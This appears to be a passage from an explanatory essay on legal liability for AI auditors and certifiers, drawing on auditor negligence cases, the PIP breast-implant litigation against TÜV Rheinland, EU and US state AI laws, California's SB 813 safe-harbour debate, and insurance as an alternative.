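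Many other states follow a more generous rule in section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law. Under this rule, a professional who carelessly supplies false information for use in business can owe compensation to a limited group of people. The professional must have intended the information to guide that group in a particular kind of transaction, or known that the client would pass it on to them for that purpose. If the vendor told the auditor that it would show the report to employers considering the tool, an employer could sue even if the auditor did not know its name. The employer must also prove that the auditor was careless and that its own reasonable reliance on the report caused its loss.

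California adopted the Restatement rule in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992). Arthur Young had approved the accounts of Osborne Computer, which showed a small profit for 1982 when the company had lost millions. Osborne went bankrupt the next year, and investors sued the auditor. The California Supreme Court held that an auditor owes a general duty of care only to its client, but that people the auditor intended to guide can sue for negligent misrepresentation. The court reasoned that the client controls the accounts and bears most of the blame for errors in them, so full liability to every investor would be out of proportion to the auditor's fault. It also thought investors could protect themselves, for example by paying for their own investigation.

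In England, the House of Lords reached a similar result in *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990). Caparo had bought shares in the electronics company Fidelity and then taken it over, relying on accounts that showed a profit of £1.3 million. Caparo claimed Fidelity had lost more than £400,000. The judges held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty of care, because Parliament required company audits to help shareholders as a body supervise the directors, not to help investors choose shares. They said such a duty requires foreseeable harm, a sufficiently close relationship, and circumstances in which it is fair, just and reasonable to impose one.

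The rejected applicants are in a worse position than any of these investors because they never read the report and so cannot say they relied on it. But part of the reasoning in *Bily* is that investors can protect themselves by commissioning a second audit or refusing to buy shares. That reasoning does not fit job applicants, who cannot test the employer's software.

The Restatement also has a wider rule, under which anyone with a public duty to provide information can be liable to all the people the duty is meant to protect. Job applicants might rely on this rule where a law requires the audit, as New York City's does. The auditor would reply that the law puts the duty on the employer. *Caparo* suggests that a legislature could help claimants by stating who a compulsory audit is for.

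Even a claimant with a recognised relationship to the auditor has to prove carelessness and causation. Carelessness is easy to show in the hiring case, because the auditor skipped a test that the contract required. Proving it would be much harder if the dispute were over a sample size or a threshold, since there are few accepted standards for AI audits. To prove causation, the claimant must show that an accurate report would have led someone to act differently. An employer that would have bought the tool anyway cannot blame the auditor for the purchase.

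### When someone is physically hurt

Courts have been more willing to hold inspectors and certifiers liable for physical injuries. Suppose audited software that looks for tumours on X-rays misses many of them on images from one brand of scanner. The auditor had images from that brand but did not test the software on them. A hospital relies on the audit, and the software misses a patient's cancer.

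In many American states, the patient could base a claim against the auditor on section 324A of the Restatement. It applies to someone who undertakes a service for another person and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect third parties. A careless provider can be liable for physical harm if its carelessness increased the danger, if it took over a duty owed to the injured person, or if anyone's reliance on the service led to the harm. The hospital's reliance on the audit can therefore support the patient's claim, even if she never read the audit. She must still prove that the auditor should have found the fault and that an earlier diagnosis would have helped her.

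In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped in new shoes that carried the Good Housekeeping seal of approval. A California appeal court let her sue the magazine's publisher for negligent misrepresentation. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), a federal court in Delaware let an injured worker pursue Underwriters Laboratories, which had approved the design of a fire extinguisher that exploded.

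English courts make a similar distinction. In *Perrett v. Collins* (1998), an inspector had certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly, and it crashed on a test flight. The Court of Appeal held that the inspector and the flying association behind him owed a duty to the injured passenger. But in 1995 the House of Lords decided that a ship surveyor who let a damaged vessel continue its voyage owed no duty to the owners of cargo worth about $6 million, which was lost when the ship sank. The judges noted that shipping contracts and insurance already divided such losses.

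These cases make an auditor of medical AI more vulnerable to liability than an auditor of hiring software. But other courts have rejected claims against certifiers whose role was too limited or too distant from the injury.

### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

The longest test of a European certifier's duty to patients began with Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. PIP chose the German testing group TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in October 1997. In March 2004, after the European Union had moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV Rheinland also certified the implants' design, which specified a silicone gel from the supplier Nusil. But since October 2002, PIP had been filling many implants with a cheap gel of its own.

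TÜV Rheinland inspected PIP 13 times between 1997 and January 2010 and never found a violation, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. The French medicines regulator discovered the wrong gel in March 2010. By then PIP had sold nearly a million implants. An estimated 400,000 people were victims, mainly in Latin America. More than half of the 30,000 women affected in France later had their implants removed. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence and died in 2019. The company went into liquidation within two weeks of the regulator's inspection, so women and distributors who wanted compensation sued its certifier, TÜV Rheinland.

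The strongest evidence against TÜV Rheinland was in PIP's purchasing records. PIP bought no Nusil gel in 2004, yet it made about 20,000 of the implants that year, as many as in the previous three years together. PIP deleted its purchases of the unauthorised ingredients from its database, but it never faked purchases of Nusil gel. TÜV Rheinland's auditors had checked the purchasing department at audits from November 2004 onwards. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), agreed that the mismatch between purchases and production was an obvious anomaly and justified an unannounced visit. PIP's staff hid the unauthorised gel only when they knew an audit was coming, so a surprise visit would have exposed them, as would a call to Nusil about its deliveries.

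TÜV Rheinland argued that its job was to check procedures by sampling, and that it had had no reason to suspect PIP. To spot the shortage, its auditors would have had to pick out one gel from many other materials, then compare orders with stocks and production. It added that until 2007 the implants ruptured about as often as other makers' did. The French criminal courts did find that the company was a victim of PIP's fraud, as TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) stresses, but a certifier that was deceived can also have been careless.

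In a German case that reached the EU's highest court, Elisabeth Schmitt claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland over PIP implants she had received in 2008 and had removed in 2012. TÜV Rheinland had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* held that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. But it has "a duty to be alert", and must take all necessary steps if evidence suggests that a device may break the rules. The court also held that the notified body's purpose is to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when patients can claim compensation.

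Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim because she had not shown that TÜV Rheinland had any such warning. In 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, the same court accepted that German law allows claims against a notified body that neglects its duties to patients.

The French courts changed direction several times. *French court rules against regulator TUV Rhineland* (DW) covers the early rulings, and *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, 2021) explains the first appeal ruling against TÜV Rheinland.

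| Date | French court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Toulon commercial court | TÜV Rheinland must pay €53 million to six distributors and 1,600 women |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | It was not at fault |
| January 2017 | Toulon commercial court | It is liable to a second, much larger group |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | The 2015 decision is void; the Paris appeal court must rehear the case |
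| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | It is liable to 13,456 women; another 6,205 have not proved that they had the certified model |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | It is liable, but only for the period from September 2006 to April 2010 |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Its fault is final; the Lyon appeal court must reconsider the period of liability and other questions |

The Cour de cassation partly overturned the 2021 Aix ruling because its dates were inconsistent. The appeal court had held TÜV Rheinland liable for implants sold since April 2001, although the fraud started in late 2002 and the auditors could first have noticed it in November 2004. In an AI case, an auditor's liability should likewise start when a careful audit would have caught the fault, which could exclude everyone the system harmed before then.

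The 13,456 women each received a provisional €3,000 for anxiety, about €40 million in total, while medical experts assessed their individual losses. In February 2023, nearly 13 years after the fraud came to light, the Aix court awarded 13 victims an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

The PIP rulings give injured people a route to compensation from a certifier, even one that certified mainly procedures. An AI company's records could contain warning signs like those in the PIP case. If a developer claims to run 50,000 safety tests before each release, but its computing logs for one release show none, an auditor who has seen the logs should ask why. However, requiring auditors to follow up on the warnings they see gives them a reason to look at fewer records. Laws can prevent this by specifying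 which records an auditor must examine.

### The body that accredited the auditor

The applicants could also sue the body that accredited the audit firm, arguing that it approved an incompetent auditor. They would have to prove that a careful accreditor would have refused or withdrawn its approval, that the vendor would then have hired a better auditor, and that this auditor would have found the fault. Most courts would probably consider the accreditor too remote from the harm to be liable, especially if the loss was purely financial.

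An important exception is *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), which concerned a man who contracted HIV from a transfusion in 1984. The association set standards for blood banks, inspected them and accredited them. New Jersey's highest court held that the association owed a duty to patients and upheld a verdict that it was 30% responsible, because it had been slow to recommend screening that could have reduced the risk. The association had great influence over how blood banks worked, and the harm was a fatal disease. An accreditor that only checks an audit firm's paperwork every few years would have a much better defence.

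Public bodies often have legal immunity. California law generally protects state agencies from claims over discretionary decisions to grant or revoke licences and certificates. This protection would probably cover the designation of independent verification organisations. In the EU, the Court of Justice has held that a directive requiring supervision does not automatically give people injured by poor supervision a right to compensation.

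### What European law now gives injured people

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Manufacturers cannot use a contract to exclude this liability.

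The patient whose cancer the X-ray software missed could therefore sue its developer. If she shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and the court must presume a defect if the developer refuses. It must also presume a defect if the software failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The developer can try to rebut each presumption.

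The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and loss of private data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so the rejected job applicants could not use it. Importers, and in some cases distributors and online platforms, can be liable when the manufacturer is outside the EU. The directive does not make auditors or notified bodies liable, so a claim against a certifier still depends on national law, as in the PIP case.

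The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sue over careless use of AI. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. Both powers could have helped rejected job applicants. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Applicants in Europe now have to rely on national law and EU discrimination law, which already shifts part of the burden of proof to the employer.

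### What Illinois and California leave to the courts

The two states that have gone furthest on AI audits regulate how auditors behave, but their laws include little about compensation for a bad audit. The Illinois Act gives people harmed by a model no right to sue under it, so they would have to bring an ordinary negligence claim. A long-standing Illinois statute protects accountants from negligence claims by anyone other than their clients, unless the accountant knew that the client wanted the work done mainly to benefit or influence the person suing. An accounting firm that audits a frontier developer might use this protection, while a specialist AI evaluator would have to rely on a broadly similar rule developed by the courts.

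The official digest of California's registry law, published by CalMatters, lists ways to discipline auditors but no right to damages for people harmed by a careless audit, so the limits in *Bily* will probably continue to apply. The law may still help an employer that relied on the report, because the auditor must sign a statement that the audit followed the law. If that statement was false and the auditor knew employers would read it, the employer could cite it in a misrepresentation claim.

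Under the reasoning in *Mobley*, an auditor probably isn't an employer's "agent", because it tests the tool and does not choose applicants. But California law also forbids anyone from aiding or abetting unlawful discrimination. An auditor who knowingly hid the age gap so that the vendor could keep selling the tool might break that rule, while one who carelessly overlooked a column probably would not.

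### How contracts move the loss

Suppose the older applicants win their full $960,000 from the employer. The employer's contract with the vendor includes an indemnity, a promise to cover certain losses, capped at one year's fees of $150,000. The vendor's contract with the auditor caps claims at the audit fee of $40,000. If the vendor and auditor each pay up to their caps, the employer bears $810,000, the vendor $110,000 and the auditor $40,000. The auditor bears about 4% of the loss, even though it could have found the fault by sorting one column. Fellows advises employers to review the indemnities, audit rights and promises about bias testing in their vendor contracts.

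A disclaimer can defeat a claim before any liability cap applies. In the English case *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1963), a bank carelessly gave a favourable credit reference, and an advertising agency lost about £17,000 by relying on it. The House of Lords accepted that careless statements can create liability, but the bank won because it had given the reference "without responsibility". An AI auditor can similarly write that its report is only for the vendor. That wording will be less convincing if the auditor knows the vendor plans to publish the report on its website.

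A narrow scope protects the auditor even better. If the vendor had ordered only the audit that New York City's law requires, which covers sex, race and ethnicity, the auditor would have had no contractual duty to look at age. The employer might still read "no significant disparities" and assume the tool was fair to everyone. A careful auditor would list the untested groups next to the conclusion.

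The law limits how far a contract can exclude or shift liability. In England, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. American securities regulators consider an accountant's independence impaired if the client agrees to cover the cost of the accountant's negligence. A similar rule for AI auditors would keep a developer from taking on the liability that gives its auditor a reason to be careful.

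### The audit report as evidence

If the auditor did check the ages and privately told the vendor about the 0.6 ratio, but the vendor sold the tool anyway, the applicants' lawyers would want that report. It would help them prove the disparity and show that the vendor knew about it. That knowledge can increase the damages, because the federal age law doubles the award for lost pay when a violation is wilful. Cooley has warned frontier developers that the Illinois audits carry the same risk.

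The May 2026 order in *Mobley* shows how a company can keep such results out of court. The plaintiffs asked for Workday's bias-testing data. The magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protected it because Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the purpose was legal advice, and the company had not given the data to a regulator. She held that Workday did not waive the privilege by mentioning its bias testing in a public fact sheet. But she ordered Workday to hand over its own workforce reports, because it uses the same tools to hire staff and the reports might show what it knew about disparities.

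Maatman and colleagues, who write for a law firm, advise companies to run bias tests under their lawyers' direction. This is sensible for a company expecting a lawsuit, but such tests provide little independent assurance, because showing the results to customers or regulators could end their legal privilege. An audit that the law requires a company to publish or send to the authorities is unlikely to be privileged at all. A cautious company may therefore commission two examinations, a thorough one that stays with its lawyers and a narrower one for the public.

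## Should passing an audit protect a company from liability?

A company that expects its audit report to be used as evidence against it has a reason to keep the audit narrow or private. A legislature could change that by offering audited companies a safe harbour, which would protect them from some lawsuits. California considered one for about nine months in 2025 and then dropped it. The idea has serious supporters, but injured people would lose some claims because of audits that nobody yet knows how to do well. For now, courts have good reason to treat a passed audit only as evidence that the company took care.

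### The rise and fall of California's shield

In March 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney replaced the text of his bill, SB 813, with a plan for private bodies that would certify AI models and applications. The attorney general would designate these bodies for three years at a time. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would be an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even if everything the plaintiff alleges is true. The only exception was for intentional misconduct.

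The bill's sponsor was Fathom, a nonprofit. Dean Ball, a policy fellow there and a former White House adviser, helped come up with the idea, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). The Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis that Fathom hoped to become a certifier and thought only a handful of organisations would qualify. Philanthropists fund Fathom and it takes no corporate donations, according to its *Open Letter*, in which scholars endorse the bill. That removes one conflict of interest, but Fathom would still have gained a public role from the law it was promoting.

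The committee's analysis harshly criticised the defence, which it read as protecting everyone who used a certified system. In one of its examples, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. Under the defence, the pedestrian's family could not sue the company or the developer.

Consumer Attorneys of California, a group of plaintiffs' lawyers, opposed the bill, as did several consumer and children's groups. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce also opposed it, although many of their members stood to gain the protection. The Chamber complained that terms such as "heightened care" had no clear meaning, and TechNet wanted California to rely on established standards bodies such as ISO.

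McNerney agreed to weaken the defence to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had exercised reasonable care, and the committee passed the bill by 10 votes to 0. The bill stalled in another committee in May. When it returned in January 2026, it no longer included the presumption. TechNet still opposed it, now partly because it lacked "clear incentives".

In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a clause, kept in the enacted law, that makes an audit relevant to a lawsuit but not decisive. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, warned that even this clause could make voluntary audits expected in practice. A plaintiff's lawyer could ask a jury why a company had never commissioned one.

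### What the presumption would have done in a trial

In the previous section's example, a patient's cancer went undetected because X-ray software worked badly with one brand of scanner. To win an ordinary negligence case against the developer, she must persuade a jury that it probably failed to take reasonable care and that this failure harmed her.

Under the March 2025 text, the developer could have defeated her claim by showing that the software was certified on the day of the injury. Under the May text, the court would have presumed that the developer had been careful, but she could have overcome that presumption with "admissible evidence the court finds contrary to the presumption", such as an engineer's email about the scanner problem that a manager had ignored.

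California has two kinds of rebuttable presumption. The first lasts only until the opposing party produces enough evidence for a jury to find the opposite, after which the jury weighs the evidence as usual. The second requires the opposing party to persuade the jury that the opposite is true. The bill's wording fits the first kind better, but neither would have changed much in this case, because a negligence plaintiff already has to produce evidence of carelessness and persuade the jury of it. The certificate might have helped the developer get a weak case dismissed early, or impressed some jurors.

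The presumption would also not have protected against a claim of strict product liability, which does not depend on carelessness. American courts disagree about when software counts as a product. Neither version would have helped the vendor of the CV-scoring tool, because losing a job opportunity is not a personal injury or property damage.

Ball's own plan, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is narrower than the March bill in some respects. It would protect a developer only from liability for harm caused by other people's misuse of a model, and the developer would lose that protection for recklessness, deceit or gross negligence.

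| Version | Who gets protection | Effect of a certificate or audit in the X-ray case | What removes the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | Any defendant | The claim fails | Intentional misconduct |
| SB 813, May 2025 | The developer | The court begins by assuming reasonable care | Contrary evidence |
| SB 813 as enacted | Nobody automatically | The jury may consider the audit | Not applicable |
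| Ball's proposal | Certified developers, for misuse by others | None, because nobody misused the software | Recklessness, deceit or gross negligence |

### The case for protection

These plans grew out of a proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They first published it as a preprint, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), and later expanded it. Hadfield and Clark argue in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that legislatures cannot turn their goals into technical rules fast enough to keep up with AI. Industry standards bodies have more expertise, but voters cannot hold them accountable for choices such as how much discrimination to tolerate.

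Under their plan, the government would set a required outcome and license several private regulators to achieve it. For self-driving cars, the outcome might be a maximum accident rate. One regulator might analyse driving data from every car, and another might find a cheaper method that works as well. Each carmaker would have to hire a regulator but could switch to another. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, while the government checked that each one's clients stayed within the limit. Officials might then have to supervise five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

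Joining is voluntary under Ball's proposal, so he offers companies protection from lawsuits as an incentive. He argues that without this protection, judges and juries with no special expertise will write the first rules for frontier developers, in whatever cases happen to reach them. Plaintiffs also tend to sue the richest company involved, which may not be the one most at fault. He compares AI to the telephone network, whose operators are not liable when a customer uses a phone to commit fraud.

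A safe harbour could also give courts a usable standard of care. Without one, a jury in the X-ray case would have to decide how many scanner brands a careful developer would test. If a certifier had required tests on every brand with more than 2% of the market, everyone would have known the rule in advance, and the certifier could have changed it within weeks when a new scanner came out. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* welcomes this predictability from a free-market viewpoint, but cautions lawmakers against fixing expectations too early about what the rules should be and who should certify compliance.

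However, SB 813 left out the part of Hadfield and Clark's plan that makes private regulation answerable to the public. The 2025 versions contained no accident rate or other measurable target. The attorney general only had to decide whether a certifier's plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk". A certifier could therefore have set both the goal and the test, and its clients would have received legal protection for passing.

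The Dispatch also points out that the offer appeals to developers only because liability is unpredictable. If courts settled on clear rules, a careful company would have less to fear from a lawsuit and less reason to pay for certification.

### What injured people would lose

Suppose the X-ray developer learns, after certification, that its software fails on one brand of scanner. Fixing the fault would cost $3 million and prevent ten injuries that would cost the patients $1 million each. If the developer expects to pay for all ten, it saves $7 million by fixing the fault. With full immunity, it saves $3 million by doing nothing, and the patients bear the $10 million. If a strong presumption let only two of the ten patients win, the developer would expect to pay $2 million, so ignoring the fault would still save it $1 million.

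Reputation and the risk of losing the certificate would counteract this. But the Senate Judiciary Committee makes the related point that if only intentional harm is punishable, companies that use certified systems are better off not looking for dangers, because a company that never looked is hard to accuse of intending harm.

Ball replies that lawsuits compensate people badly anyway. By most estimates, he writes, victims get only about half of the money, and the rest covers lawyers and other costs. A federal programme for people injured by vaccines gives them about 85%. On those figures, the ten patients might receive about $5 million of a $10 million payout through the courts, or $8.5 million through a similar programme. This is a good argument for a compensation programme, but neither Ball's plan nor SB 813 would create one, so a patient whose claim the safe harbour blocked would receive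 nothing.

The committee also feared a race to the bottom, in which certifiers lower their standards to win clients. Hadfield and Clark take the same risk seriously, citing the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were protected from liability for mistaken ratings and had no formal government oversight. They also warn that if only two or three companies build a certain kind of AI, there may be too little business to keep several private regulators competing.

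Ball proposes revoking the licence of a negligent certifier, which would strip all its clients of liability protection. Developers would then have a reason to avoid a certifier known to be lenient. But the penalty may be too severe to use. If four of six frontier developers shared a certifier, revoking its licence over one client's failure would expose three others that might have done nothing wrong. Officials would hesitate to do that, so the certifier with the most clients would be the least likely to be punished.

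Revocation would also come too late for people already hurt. Under the 2025 versions of SB 813, a developer's protection from liability depended on whether its system was certified at the time of the injury. Consumer groups that opposed the bill noted that a developer would keep this protection even while the attorney general was acting against the certifier.

A certificate can also remain in force after the company updates the model. SB 813 would have made each certifier specify which updates needed a new certificate. That was sensible, but a certifier competing for clients would have had a reason to let companies make substantial updates without one.

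### Conditions that could make protection fairer

One possible condition is that the certifier pays damages when it carelessly certifies a dangerous system. This would give it a strong reason to be strict and give the patients someone to sue. But a firm that charges $40,000 for an audit cannot pay $10 million in damages unless it has insurance or large reserves. If the law required neither, nobody could collect the judgments, but requiring both might leave the market to a few big accounting firms. American law makes it hard for outsiders to sue an auditor, so the legislature would have to create this right explicitly.

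The law could also withdraw protection from a company that concealed something from the auditor. This would improve the audits, since developers would have a reason to hand over the tests that went badly. But concealment is hard to prove. The patient learns about the engineer's email only if the court orders the developer to produce its documents, and a defence that ends the case at the outset would prevent that. A workable law would let plaintiffs compare what the company gave the auditor with the company's own records before the judge rules on the protection.

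Protection could also depend on the size of the harm. Ball suggests that the full safe harbour might apply only below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage, with a presumption of care or no protection above it. Developers could still be held liable for the largest disasters, but victims of smaller accidents, which are the most likely to happen, would be left unprotected.

With all these conditions, a safe harbour might suit a product such as the X-ray software, where a regulator could set a maximum miss rate and check the software's results against later diagnoses. It suits a general-purpose model much less well, because nobody has agreed on what such a model must achieve.

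### What the law already allows

Consumer Attorneys of California argued that careful companies don't need a new defence, because they can already tell a jury that they followed a good standard. Under American negligence law, a company can generally use its compliance with an industry standard, or even a safety statute, as evidence of reasonable care, but a jury may still decide that a careful company would have done more.

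The classic example is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner responsible, reasoning that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a necessary precaution. AI developers could easily be as slow, particularly if they help write the standards.

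American law sometimes gives much stronger protection to products that pass an outside review. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked most state-law claims over medical devices that had gone through the Food and Drug Administration's full approval process, which took the agency about 1,200 hours per device. In 1996 the court had allowed claims over a pacemaker cleared through a shorter review, which took about 20 hours and mainly compared the device with older ones. After full approval, a manufacturer also needs the agency's permission to make changes that affect the device's safety. By that standard, few AI audits in 2026 are thorough enough to justify blocking a patient's claim.

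Some states give a defence to companies that follow the NIST AI Risk Management Framework. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a company can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. The company does not need an outside audit. The defence applies to enforcement by the state attorney general. The act gives private individuals no right to sue, so an injured patient would have to rely on ordinary tort law.

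Colorado's 2024 AI Act contained a similar defence for companies that found and corrected a violation while following the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. It also created a presumption that companies had taken reasonable care against discrimination if they met the act's other requirements. The legislature postponed the act, then replaced it in 2026 before it took effect. The new law relies mainly on notices, explanations and human review, and has no general duty of care that such a presumption could apply to.

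Defences of this kind depend on whether a company substantially complies with the framework, which is hard to check because the framework is vague. An attorney general can at least investigate before accepting the company's claim that it complies, but a private plaintiff facing the same defence would have to pay experts to dispute it.

### Insurance as an alternative

Insurers can reward audits without taking away anyone's right to sue. An insurer might charge the X-ray developer $200,000 a year without an audit and $140,000 with a good one. If the software then injures a patient, she can still sue, and the insurer pays up to the policy limit. Because the insurer loses money if the auditor was too lenient, it has a better reason than the developer to choose a strict one.

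In the 1890s, when electric wiring was causing fires, insurers funded the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. AIUC now sells insurance alongside its certificate for AI agents. Armilla, a Canadian company, assesses a model before arranging cover through the Lloyd's market in London, and the policy can pay out if the model later performs much worse than it did in the assessment.

Other insurers are moving away from covering AI risks. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses, written by the data company Verisk, that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for some of its professional and directors' policies. A company may therefore discover only after making a claim that its insurance does not cover a chatbot's mistakes. Ball describes a similar retreat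 in the 1980s, when uncertainty about liability made insurance unaffordable, and sometimes unavailable, for vaccine makers, day-care centres and even towns.

Insurers hesitate partly because they have few past losses to learn from. A car insurer with 100,000 customers and 5,000 claims in a year knows its claim rate is about 5%, with a margin of error of roughly 0.14 percentage points. An insurer that has covered 200 AI products for a year without a claim knows only that the rate is probably below 1.5%. If an average claim costs $5 million, the expected cost per policy could be anywhere from almost nothing to $75,000. The insurer may charge for the worst case, and careful companies may then decide the cover isn't worth the price. More years of data will help less than they do with cars, because past claims will involve older AI models.

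AI failures can also happen all at once. Suppose 1,000 employers use the same CV-scoring tool, and each has a policy that pays up to $1 million. If each employer has an independent 1% chance of a claim each year, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than 20. If there is instead a 1% chance each year that a fault in the shared model affects every employer, the average is still ten claims a year. But the insurer pays nothing in most years and up to $1 billion in a bad one, so it must hold far more money in reserve or refuse most customers.

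An audit can reduce this uncertainty by showing which model each customer uses, how it performed in tests and whether the vendor can quickly withdraw a faulty version. It cannot show how often an untested kind of failure will occur. Insurers also care only about losses they might have to pay for. The older job applicants in the previous section lost an average of $240 each and would rarely sue alone, so an insurer would have little reason to demand an audit that compared results by age.

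The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which applies to nuclear power, is the closest American precedent for disasters too large for any insurer to cover. Each large reactor site must carry $500 million of private insurance, and after a serious accident all the operators contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The law caps the operators' liability, but in the most serious accidents they give up the right to argue that they were not negligent. The 2025 versions of SB 813 would have protected AI developers without requiring any insurance or compensation fund.
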